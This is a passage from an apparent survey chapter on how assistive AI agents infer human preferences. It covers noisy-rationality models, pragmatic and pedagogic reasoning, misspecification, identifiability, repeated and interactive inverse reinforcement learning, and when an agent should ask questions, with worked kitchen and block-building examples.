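A higher β makes this onion more informative, but a person who sometimes makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. Suppose the agent knows that she prefers soup to salad and wants to know by how much. A person who never makes mistakes chooses soup every evening, whether it is worth one point more than salad or three. With β = 1, she chooses soup on 73 percent of evenings if the difference is one point and 95 percent if it is three, so the agent can estimate the difference by counting. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves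 that there are problems in which a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about θ while a noisy person's policy reveals it completely. The agent sees only individual actions, so it may need many of them to estimate the policy.

A human's systematic biases can help in the same way if the agent knows about them. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much she valued speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes tried to overtake by going off the road, but only if she valued speed highly. Watching the three-step driver removed about half of the agent's uncertainty about θ, while watching the seven-step driver removed less than one percent.

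### A ladder of four players

The formula needs a value for each action, and that value depends on whether the person considers how the agent will respond.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac handle this with a ladder of four players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

1. A human who ignores the agent. She values each action by what she would earn if she finished the task alone, and chooses by the exponential formula. This is an expert demonstration with occasional mistakes.
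2. A literal agent, which assumes that it is watching that human. It updates its belief with her choice probabilities and favors replies that look good under the new belief.
3. A pedagogic human, who anticipates the literal agent. For each action, she works out what the agent would conclude, how it would reply and what the pair would earn.
4. A pragmatic agent, which assumes that it is watching the pedagogic human. It updates its belief with her choice probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

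Only the pragmatic agent acts in the real task. The other three players are part of its calculation.

Fisac had worked on the same idea nine years earlier with Gates and other colleagues, in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). Instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps, they looked for a human policy and a way of interpreting it that fit each other, so that the human chooses well given how the agent will interpret her, and the agent interprets her correctly given how she chooses. They took this approach from cognitive science, where it describes a teacher who picks examples for a learner who knows they are being taught.

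Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Salad needs chopped spinach, and soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach. The human wants soup, but the agent initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits instead of adding spinach, and the pragmatic agent takes this as a sign that she wants soup, as with the pause in the sandwich game. The literal agent doesn't make this inference and the pair fails, although the human acts the same way with both agents.

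With four recipes that the agent considered equally likely, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| Human's β | Expert demonstration and literal agent | Pedagogic human and pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

Both players differ between the two columns, so these figures do not show how much the pragmatic reading contributed by itself. They were also calculated for humans who behave exactly as the agent expects.

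*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) objects that a human who picks the best signal for each goal separately may pick the same signal for two goals, and then even a perfect pragmatic agent cannot tell the goals apart. Lazarski and Fisac's theorem identifies a class of games in which this does not happen.

### The limit on what a literal agent can learn

Lazarski and Fisac use a block-building task with two possible shapes, one wide and one tall, each made of four blocks. The human puts down the first block and the agent puts another on top. Both shapes contain these two blocks, so neither player has learned anything yet. Each player has one block left. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

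Let b be the agent's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape. She puts her block at the side. A person who ignores the agent and makes no mistakes would always do this if she wanted the wide shape. If she wanted the tall shape, she could start with either block, so she would do it half the time. The literal agent therefore computes

P(wide | side) = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

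With b = 0.2, this is 0.4 / 1.2, or one third. The agent still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had put her block on top, the agent would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have completed it with a block at the side. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it. The same is true whenever b is below one third.

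A higher β does not help, because the formula already assumes that she makes no mistakes. The limit comes from the tie between two equally good ways to start the tall shape. In general, if the observed action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for the only alternative, the literal agent's belief in the true goal cannot rise above

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

This limits what the agent can learn from one action. In a longer task with the same ambiguity at every step, each block she placed at the side would double the odds of the wide shape, and three of them would raise the agent's belief in that shape from 0.2 to about 0.67. In this task, the structure is finished before she can place another block.

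### How a pragmatic agent gets past it

The pedagogic human compares her options by how the literal agent would reply. Suppose b = 0.2 and the literal agent itself chooses by the exponential formula with β = 1. After a block at the side, it is unsure which shape she wants, and it replies with another block at the side 34 percent of the time. After a block on top, it is certain that she wants the tall shape, but still makes the mistake of adding a second block on top 12 percent of the time. Her expected points are:

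| What she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she wants the wide shape, she should put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, the tie is now broken and she should put it on top, because the literal agent is then less likely to spoil the shape. Suppose a pragmatic agent expects her to reason this way and make no mistakes. When she puts a block at the side, it assigns probability 1 to her wanting the wide shape and completes it.

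The result depends on the literal agent making some mistakes. If it always took the action it thought best, a person who wanted the tall shape would get it with either block, so she would have no reason to prefer one. As the literal agent becomes more reliable, her reason to prefer the top block shrinks exponentially for b below one third, and she has to choose more carefully for her action to be a clear signal.

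Real people also have a finite β. If the pragmatic agent assumes the human's β is 5, its belief after a block at the side is 0.71. If it assumes a β of 1, the belief is only 0.31, slightly below the literal agent's limit of one third. A pragmatic reading therefore helps here only if people choose carefully and the agent has good reason to expect them to.

Lazarski and Fisac's theorem requires two conditions in the current state and for the current belief:

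- **Distinct signals.** For every possible goal, the actions that are best for a pedagogic human with that goal are not best for a human with any other goal.
- **No cost.** After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the agent had known the goal from the start.

If both conditions hold, a perfectly rational pedagogic human and pragmatic agent form an optimal pair of policies, because her action reveals the goal, the agent then acts with full knowledge of it, and no pair can earn more than that. The block task qualifies because either signal still allows the full two points. The paperclips-and-staples example does not, since the human there gives up some reward to teach. An algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. If two goals share a best signal, it reports that the method does not apply,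 and Lazarski and Fisac leave such games to future work.

For their experiments, they computed the agents' beliefs in the block task over a range of priors and values of β. As the human's β rises, the literal agent's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic agent's belief approaches certainty, even from a prior of 0.01. These results confirm the algebra, but no people took part, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would place the blocks as the pedagogic human does.

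### Should the agent assume that people are teaching?

Suppose some people ignore the agent. A person who wants the tall shape and starts with a block at the side, as she might half the time, now misleads the pragmatic agent into building the wide one. With b = 0.2 and no mistakes by anyone, the four possible pairs earn these averages:

| Human | Agent | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2.0 |
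| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.6 |
| Gives an expert demonstration | Literal | 1.6 |
| Gives an expert demonstration | Pragmatic | 1.2 |

The pragmatic agent is the better choice here only if more than half of people are pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this ranking holds in every game where the players share a reward, though some pairs may tie. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pragmatic agent as with a literal one, because the pragmatic agent is the best response to her. With a literal agent, a pedagogic human does at least as well as one who gives expert demonstrations, because she chooses her actions to improve on those demonstrations, even if she doesn't choose perfectly. A human who gives expert demonstrations does at least as well with a literal agent as with a pragmatic one, because the literal agent is the best response to those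 demonstrations. So it is safer for an agent to wrongly assume that the human isn't teaching than to wrongly assume that she is.

The pragmatic agent still ranks higher when people really do teach. To test this in practice, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from sixty people for an earlier study. Each person moved around a grid with a goal worth ten points and tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The experimenters told the other group that another person would use their demonstration on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. This second group tended to visit several safe colors and loop over safe tiles.

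Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic agent and counted how often each identified the right reward function. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic agent did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal agent did with people who were. But the literal agent also did slightly better than the pragmatic agent with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The safer reading is that the pragmatic agent showed no advantage even with the people it was designed for.

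The pragmatic agent did have an advantage with simulated teachers, which suggests that real teachers behave differently from the model. The pedagogic model described only 70.0 percent of people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In the other group, the literal model was better for 89.7 percent. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group in which only 70 percent taught, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal agent's hardly changed. This explains part of the result, but the pragmatic agent would still have been ahead at 90 percent, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

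Giving the pragmatic agent a human model that predicted people's moves better did not help either. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show why it might not. In kitchen terms, suppose that an onion always means soup, lettuce always means salad, and bread could mean either. Three people want soup, and one of them takes bread while two take onion. Six want salad, and two of them take bread while four take lettuce. One human model predicts that a third of each group takes bread. Another predicts the same for soup cooks, but that two thirds of salad cooks take bread. The first model predicts the nine choices better because it correctly predicts how often salad cooks take lettuce. But lettuce always means salad, so the agent needs the model only to interpret bread. When someone takes bread, the first model gives soup and salad even odds, while the second gives salad a probability of two thirds,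 which is more accurate because two of the three people who took bread wanted salad.

These data are a limited test of assistance because participants expected a human learner and gave demonstrations without seeing any response, and the agents only had to name a reward function. In the twelve-person cooking pilot by Malik and colleagues, where the agent did respond, results slightly favored the agent that expected teaching. Neither study settles the question, and Milli and Dragan suggest instead building agents that are easier for people to teach.

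Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic agent is valuable even if its model of the human is inaccurate, because it responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome. The block task supports part of this. When b = 0.2, nobody can get the wide shape with the literal agent, but anyone who knows how the pragmatic agent reacts can get either shape with it. People who don't know how it reacts can do worse (last row of the table). Their argument is strongest when people can learn how the agent responds and adjust, but Lazarski and Fisac did not test whether people do this.

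### Literal and pragmatic language models

Researchers can prompt a language model to read messages literally or pragmatically, without having it explicitly calculate beliefs. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tried this in another block-building task. Three models acted as directors, each seeing one side of a target structure, and a fourth, the builder, placed the blocks. The researchers prompted the pragmatic builder to consider whether each message met the philosopher Paul Grice's standards for cooperative conversation, such as being truthful, relevant and clear. They told the literal builder to take messages at face value.

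Pragmatic prompting helped in only one of the main comparisons. In that comparison, GPT-4.1-mini played both the directors and the builder, and the builder had a tool for estimating how useful each move would be. With pragmatic prompting, the players added 8.7 percentage points to the completed structure over twenty turns, compared with 5.8 points under the standard prompt (p ≈ 0.05). With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the figures were 8.4 and 7.9, no real difference. VanderHoeven and colleagues think the newer model's messages were already clear enough to be read literally. Without the tool, pragmatic prompting did not help with either set of directors.

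Communication was the main difficulty, since a single builder that could see the whole target finished more than 90 percent of the structure. All the players were models, and VanderHoeven and colleagues make no specific claims about how people and language models cooperate. Their result does fit one part of the theory, that the value of a pragmatic listener depends on who is speaking.

### When the human model is wrong

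People depart from the exponential formula in many ways besides teaching, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating their luck. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an agent that treated such biases as random noise sometimes ended up with a worse belief than the prior it started with. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid may walk to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away for her to consider. The agent concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

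The agent often inferred preferences much better when it modeled the right type of bias, even if it got the degree wrong. For example, an agent that modeled the human as short-sighted could misjudge how far ahead she planned and still learn more about her preferences than one that assumed her mistakes were random.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the estimate of θ. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse prediction of the other. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a human who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the agent's estimate of θ is badly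 wrong. The construction changes her behavior at exactly the actions the agent happened to see, so it is unlikely to describe a real person.

Under a further assumption, the error stays under control:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the human and the model

The assumption is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of θ, with c measuring how strongly it curves. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this assumption. However, in their tests on grids and a moon-landing game, some of which used human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in θ.

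The two sets of results are compatible because treating a short-sighted person as a careful planner with random lapses is a large error, and the bound does not rule out damage from large errors. The bound suggests that improving a human model is worthwhile even if the model never becomes perfect, whether researchers design it by hand or fit it to recordings of people.

### When the true preference is not on the list

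The preferences the agent considers may also leave out the one the human has. Suppose the human wants stew, but the agent considers only soup and salad. Over a hundred similar choices, she takes the onion sixty times. Someone who wanted soup would have taken it about eighty times, and someone who wanted salad about thirty. Neither fits well, but soup fits slightly better, so Bayes' rule gives odds of about 6,000 to 1 in its favor and the agent becomes almost certain, wrongly, that she wants soup.

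*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this. When the truth is outside the set of hypotheses, the agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows that this result needs further technical assumptions, though they matter little for a choice between two dishes. More data makes the agent more confident without making it right, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another and doesn't test whether any of them is good.

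*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by having the agent infer β along with θ. If some θ explains the person's actions well, the agent infers a high β and learns as usual. If none does, her actions look random under every θ, so the agent infers a low β and its belief about θ stays close to the prior.

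In one test of this method, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, and the agent's model of what a person might care about included distance from the laptop, its belief settled on the right θ with a high β. In another demonstration, a person pushed the moving arm to keep the cup upright, but the agent's model included only distance from the table. With a fixed β, the agent treated the pushes as evidence about the table and began to move erratically. With an estimated β, it mostly ignored them, because they were an inefficient way to change the cup's distance from the table and so led to a low estimate of β.

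The agent still does not learn to keep the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues also point out that it can mistake a missing preference for ordinary noise, especially when its set of hypotheses is large. In the stew example, an agent that can adjust β could explain the cook choosing onions sixty times in a hundred by concluding that she wants soup but chooses carelessly, with a β of about 0.3. It would have to see her make other kinds of choices, such as whether to brown the meat, to discover that neither dish fits.

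## How much can be learned from one round to the next?

An agent that sees a person make only one kind of choice may never learn her full preferences, even if its model of her is correct and her true preferences are among those it considers. If a person who never makes mistakes chooses soup over salad every evening, watching her for another hundred evenings won't show whether she prefers stew to soup. To learn that, the agent has to see her in a different situation.

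### Many preferences fit the same behavior

A preference is identifiable if behavior could in principle reveal it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behavior might not reveal a preference. One is that the units of reward are arbitrary. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. No experiment can distinguish these lists, but the ambiguity is harmless because an agent that serves one also serves the other.

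The other reason is that two preferences may differ in a way that matters in other situations but not in the one the agent has watched. Observing the human in more situations can resolve this. Each policy she shows rules out every reward function under which a different action would have been better, so the remaining reward functions must be consistent with her behavior in all the situations observed.

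Under the exponential choice model, the human's mistakes help show how strongly she prefers soup to salad. In a task with many steps, though, her choices reflect the total value of each action, which combines its immediate reward with the rewards it leads to later. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the agent can recover her reward function, up to an added constant, if it sees her policy for that same reward function in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

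The agent also needs to know those discount factors. In a toy problem with two demonstrators, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that every pair of assumed discount factors led to a reward function that explained the behavior perfectly, but about 40 percent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

Some preferences stay hidden whatever the agent does. A person may love rain, but if nothing she does affects the weather, her actions can't show it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an agent can't fully identify the reward, however many demonstrators it observes, when part of the state is outside their control in this way. The agent may still learn enough to act well in another environment.

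### Five evenings and one threshold

Suppose a clean counter before dinner is worth θ points to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1. Cleaning delays dinner, which loses her c points, and both players know c. She cleans if θ is greater than c, so the agent learns each evening whether θ is above or below c. The true value of θ is 0.7.

If the threshold is 0.5 every evening, she always cleans. The first evening rules out every value of θ below 0.5 and the other four add no information, so after five evenings θ could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

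Now let the agent vary the threshold by doing more or less of the cleaning itself. Each evening it sets c to the middle of the remaining interval:

| Evening | Threshold | Does she clean? | Remaining interval for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Yes | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | Yes | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | No | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

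The final interval has length 1/32. Another five evenings would reduce it to 1/1,024.

A single mistake by the human makes this search fail. If she does the wrong thing on one evening in ten, she gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the final interval misses θ 41 percent of the time. The agent could try each threshold on three evenings and go by the majority, which raises its chance of success to 87 percent but takes fifteen evenings. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) shows that with this approach, the number of repetitions per threshold has to grow as the search gets longer.

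The agent does better to keep a belief over the possible values and set each threshold at the median of that belief. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein's work on sending a number over an unreliable channel. After the human cleans on the first evening, the agent gives probability 0.9 to values above 0.5, so the next threshold is 0.72 instead of 0.75. If that first choice was a mistake, later choices can correct the belief. The expected error still falls exponentially with the number of choices.

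In a long search for one of n equal intervals, with a probability p of error each time, the number of choices needed is roughly

log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do substantially better, and *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives a method that comes close to this limit. The search takes nearly twice as long as with a human who never errs when p = 0.1, and 3.6 times as long when p = 0.2.

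These formulas assume that mistakes are equally likely at every threshold. Under the exponential model, mistakes become more common as the threshold approaches θ. With β = 10, the human makes the wrong choice 12 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.5, but 45 percent of the time at 0.71875, where the two options are worth almost the same to her. The last digits of θ are therefore the hardest to learn, but they also matter least, since an error of 0.02 in θ loses her at most 0.02 points per evening.

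### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Describing real preferences takes many numbers, and the agent often can't choose what to test. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a human who brings the same background preferences, θ, to a series of tasks. In one of their examples, the task reward R is for parking a car, while θ covers the general principles of good driving, such as not boxing in the neighbors. The agent knows R but not θ, and the human wants the policy that is best for θ + R.

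In each task, the agent proposes a policy. The human accepts it if its value, measured as average reward per step, is within ε of the best possible. Otherwise she corrects the agent by showing it her own policy. The aim is to minimize the number of corrections. Because R is in known units, it also fixes the scale of θ, just as the penalty for a late dinner fixed the scale for the clean counter.

**When the agent chooses the tasks** and the human demonstrates her policy in each one, it can run the threshold search on every state at once. In each state, she can either stay there for good or move to a reference state worth zero. Her choice shows whether that state's total reward is above or below zero, and the agent adjusts R to halve the remaining interval. If every entry of θ starts between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01. In general, the number of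 demonstrations is O(log(1/ε)), where ε is now the error allowed in each entry of θ, and it does not depend on the number of states. But each demonstration covers the whole policy, so with a thousand states the human makes a thousand choices each time. The agent must also be free to invent very artificial tasks.

Amin and Singh had already shown that varying the environment can achieve this without changing the task reward. If the agent can only pick from a fixed set of environments, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best it can do.

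When nature chooses the tasks, they can arrive in any order, including the worst possible one. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent still needs only O(d² log(d/ε)) corrections, where d is the number of unknown entries in θ.

In the proof, the agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every θ it still considers possible. It follows the policy that is best for the θ at the center. When the human corrects it, her policy is better than the agent's by more than ε under the true θ, but no better under the θ at the center. This tells the agent which side of a flat cut through the center contains the true θ. The agent discards the other half and replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains the remaining half.

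Each correction shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The shrinking has to stop, because no correction ever removes a θ whose entries are all within ε/2 of the true ones. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible final volume gives

number of corrections ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

With ten unknown entries and ε = 0.1, each correction removes at least 4.4 percent of the volume, and the agent needs at most 1,064 corrections over any number of tasks. With twenty entries, the limit is about 4,360.

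The number of corrections must depend on d. Amin and colleagues imagine an opponent who goes through the entries one by one and sets each threshold in the middle of what the agent still considers possible. The agent is wrong half the time, so halving all d intervals takes d/2 corrections on average. Reaching an accuracy of ε this way takes on the order of d log(1/ε) corrections.

The upper bound limits how often the agent errs, but not when the errors happen. If the same task comes up a thousand times, the agent can copy the human's first demonstration and never err, but it learns nothing that would help with an unfamiliar task later. The agent may also never identify θ.

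Showing a complete policy is hard for a person, so in another version the human demonstrates a single run, starting from the state where the agent went wrong. If she started from the beginning, she might never reach that state. One run is a noisy sample of her policy, so the agent collects a batch of corrections before each cut. This multiplies the bound by about 1/ε².

### Many cheap mistakes

In a related problem, the human picks the best option from a set that changes every round, and the agent sees her choice whether or not it predicted well. The loss is the total value given up by following the agent's predictions instead of her choices. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, give a fast method that keeps this loss to O(n ln T) over T rounds, where n is the number of unknown weights. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles that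 bound. They also prove that no method can avoid a loss proportional to n.

Even if the total grows slowly, it has no limit. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) explains that the difficulty comes from rounds in which two options are almost tied, and describes a practical finite limit as an important open problem. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) has since provided one for options that consist of whole numbers within fixed ranges, such as how many of each item to buy. It assumes that the human has a single best option in every round and always chooses it. The limit on the loss grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of weights, while the limit on the number of mistakes grows exponentially. The agent might therefore make a huge number of mistakes, but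 nearly all of them would have to cause very little loss.

### Interactive inverse reinforcement learning

An agent that works alongside the human can change her situation by changing its own behavior. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a game in which the agent commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the human sees it and chooses her response. In a maze, for example, the agent decides which doors to unlock and the human decides where to go. Each commitment gives her a different maze, and her route depends on both the maze and what she wants.

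By the main theorem, if the agent can create any transition probabilities through its choice of policy, and the human responds optimally, her response to a single well-chosen policy reveals her entire reward function, apart from its units.

Suppose, for example, that soup is worth 1 to the human, salad 0 and stew 0.7. In one situation, the agent gives her a choice between stew and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of soup and a 30 percent chance of salad. Both are worth 0.7 to her, and she takes the lottery. Given the same choice in a second situation, she takes the stew. In a third, she takes soup over salad. The only reward functions that fit all three choices put stew exactly 70 percent of the way from salad to soup.

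But to design that lottery, the agent would already have to know the answer. In practice, the theorem offers a way to check a guess in one episode, and even this check depends on how the human breaks ties. If she takes the stew both times, the agent learns only that stew is worth at least 70 percent. Kleine Büning and colleagues also acknowledge that the power to create any environment is a very strong assumption.

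### A good episode now or a revealing one

The agent may learn nothing from the commitment that earns the most reward in the next episode. Suppose the left room of a maze contains 1 point. The right room contains 3 points with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty, and only the human knows which. The agent can open the left door and earn 1 point per episode. It can also open both doors, which takes longer and reduces the score by 0.4 points. The human then goes right only if the points are there.

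Opening both doors earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.4 = 0.8 points, 0.2 less than opening the left door. Afterwards the agent knows which door to open and earns an average of 1.2 points per episode. Over two episodes, the plans earn the same on average. Over ten, opening both doors in the first episode earns an average of 11.6 points, while always opening the left door earns 10.

Kleine Büning and colleagues' main algorithm picks a reward function that fits everything seen so far, without calculating this trade-off. It commits to the best policy for that reward function, then discards the reward functions that the human's response rules out. They prove that the average loss per episode falls to zero under two conditions. Whenever a wrong guess leads to a poor joint policy, at least one of the human's optimal responses must be a mistake according to that guess, and the human must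 break ties between optimal responses at random.

The two-room maze violates this condition. An agent that wrongly guesses that the right room is empty opens the left door, and the human goes left, as the agent expected. Picking the guess at random helps, because the agent will sometimes guess that the right room is full and open the right door. Kleine Büning and colleagues found that random picks improved exploration in their experiments. An agent that acted on its average estimate would value the right room at 0.3 points and never open that door. Their algorithm for humans who make mistakes acts on an average estimate, so it could get stuck this way.

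They tested both algorithms with simulated humans. In one test, the pair moved a cart around a seven-by-seven grid containing rewards of 1, 2 and 3 points. The human knew where the rewards were and steered, while the agent unlocked two of the four doors around the cart at each step. The other test used randomly generated problems with 200 states. When the human played perfectly and her whole policy was visible, the agent that varied its commitments soon lost much less per episode than one that learned only from her response to the first commitment.

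The second comparison is more informative about repetition. The human made mistakes, and the agent did not know her β and saw only single runs averaging about ten steps. Extra runs in the same environment improved the agent's estimate, but runs in new environments improved it much more. These results are averages over only five or ten trials, and no real people took part.

### When the human errs or θ changes

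The limits on corrections, Kitaoka's finite bounds and the guarantees for the main interactive algorithm all assume a human who always acts optimally and a θ that never changes. These assumptions allow the agent to discard a possible θ permanently after a single observation. If the human gives a bad demonstration, the agent may discard the true θ, and no later demonstration can bring it back. If 5 percent of demonstrations are wrong, the chance that a hundred are all correct is 0.6 percent.

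Sakaue and colleagues' approach copes better with mistakes. If the human's errors lose her a total of Δ over T rounds, the bound on the agent's loss becomes O(n ln T + √(Δ n ln T)). Even if she loses a little in every round, the agent's average loss per round still goes to zero. However, they measure the agent's loss against what she actually chose, including her mistakes.

Mistakes also change which commitment is best. Suppose the human can go straight to a room with 3 points, or into a side passage where the agent can offer her 1 point or nothing. A human who makes no mistakes goes straight to the room. One who follows the exponential model with β = 1 earns 2.76 points on average if the agent offers the point and 2.86 if it doesn't, because she enters the passage less often when it is empty. Yet if she starts in the passage, the agent should offer the point. Kleine Büning and colleagues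 prove that, with such humans, there may be no commitment that is best from every starting state. This rules out the usual exact planning methods, so they use an approximation instead.

A change in θ can mislead the agent even if the human never errs. After five evenings, the agent in the cleaning example had narrowed θ to between 0.6875 and 0.71875. If the value of a clean counter to the human then drops to 0.3, she won't clean at any threshold the agent tries. The agent's interval will shrink toward 0.6875, so its estimate will become more precise but stay far from 0.3.

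## When should the agent ask, wait or act?

So far the agent has learned by watching what the human does. It could also ask her what she wants, which takes up her time but can save many rounds of guessing. Or it could propose an action and wait for her approval.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that the human wants soup rather than salad, and she will want the same dish in every round. The agent earns 1 point each time it makes the right dish and 0 otherwise, but it doesn't see the points. Asking her loses the agent 0.5 points and reveals which dish she wants.

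Over n rounds, guessing soup every time earns 0.7n points on average, while asking first earns n − 0.5. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting, ignoring any penalty for learning it. Here it is 0.3n. With one round left, that is 0.3 points, less than the 0.5 points lost by asking. With two rounds left it is 0.6, so asking earns more on average when at least two rounds remain.

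If the agent is 90 percent sure, an answer gains only 0.1 points per round, so asking is worthwhile only if the game lasts at least six rounds. At 99 percent, the game must last at least 51 rounds. An agent that will work with someone for years should therefore ask about things that an agent helping for one evening should guess. It should also ask early, because in the 70 percent case each round of delay loses 0.3 points on average.

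Asking is worth less if the human would soon reveal the answer anyway. If her own cooking in round one would show what she wants, asking beforehand only prevents a mistake in that round. The question is then worth 0.3 points no matter how many rounds follow, and the agent should watch instead.

People also give careless answers. If the human's answer is right 80 percent of the time, an agent that follows it will be right 80 percent of the time instead of 70, and asking is worthwhile only over six or more rounds. If her answer is right 65 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, even though it reduces the agent's uncertainty on average. Hearing "salad" would lower the probability the agent assigns to her wanting soup from 0.70 to 0.56, so the agent would make soup whichever answer she gave.

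*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses expected value in this way for robots that ask people to compare two possible actions. The robot uses it to decide which actions to ask about and when to interrupt.

### Learning and acting in one process

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an agent should be able to start acting before it finishes learning what the human wants. In the design they call reward learning, one module estimates what the human wants and a second module acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single process does both, so the agent can plan to ask a question halfway through a task. Shah explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

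Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice but can't reach her while she is at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. If the crust takes an hour and the filling half an hour, the pie is ready half an hour after she arrives. If the robot had to learn her preference before doing anything, the pie would be ready an hour and a half after she arrives. If the robot didn't wait for her, it would have to guess the filling, and if all three were equally likely, it would be wrong two times in three.

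Planning also helps the agent choose relevant questions. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner likes to eat dinner, what color she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three questions are about her preferences, so a module that only estimates θ would not rule any of them out. An agent that plans can predict which situations are likely to come up and wait to ask about the others until they become likely.

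The agent can also help with a task while it is still learning what the task is. In another of Shah's examples, a robot is loading the dishwasher when it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. An agent that learns first and helps later could watch her make the whole pie and help only the next time. Not all help during a task is assistance of this kind. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tests assistance in the video game Minecraft, criticizes autocomplete tools such as Copilot for predicting or replacing a user's actions instead of complementing them.

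*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same idea to an agent that advises people. The agent learns while it advises, so it can reduce its uncertainty about a person's preferences and biases where they matter for the current decision.

Shah and colleagues also show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, with one phase for communicating and a later phase for acting. An optimal assistive agent can't do worse than a reward learner, because it could always choose to learn first if that were best. Real agents may not plan well enough to benefit from the extra freedom, and Shah says the paper considers only optimal agents, not how to build them. An agent trained on human feedback could still act as an assistant, so the result isn't an argument against that kind of training.

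### Clarifying questions from language models

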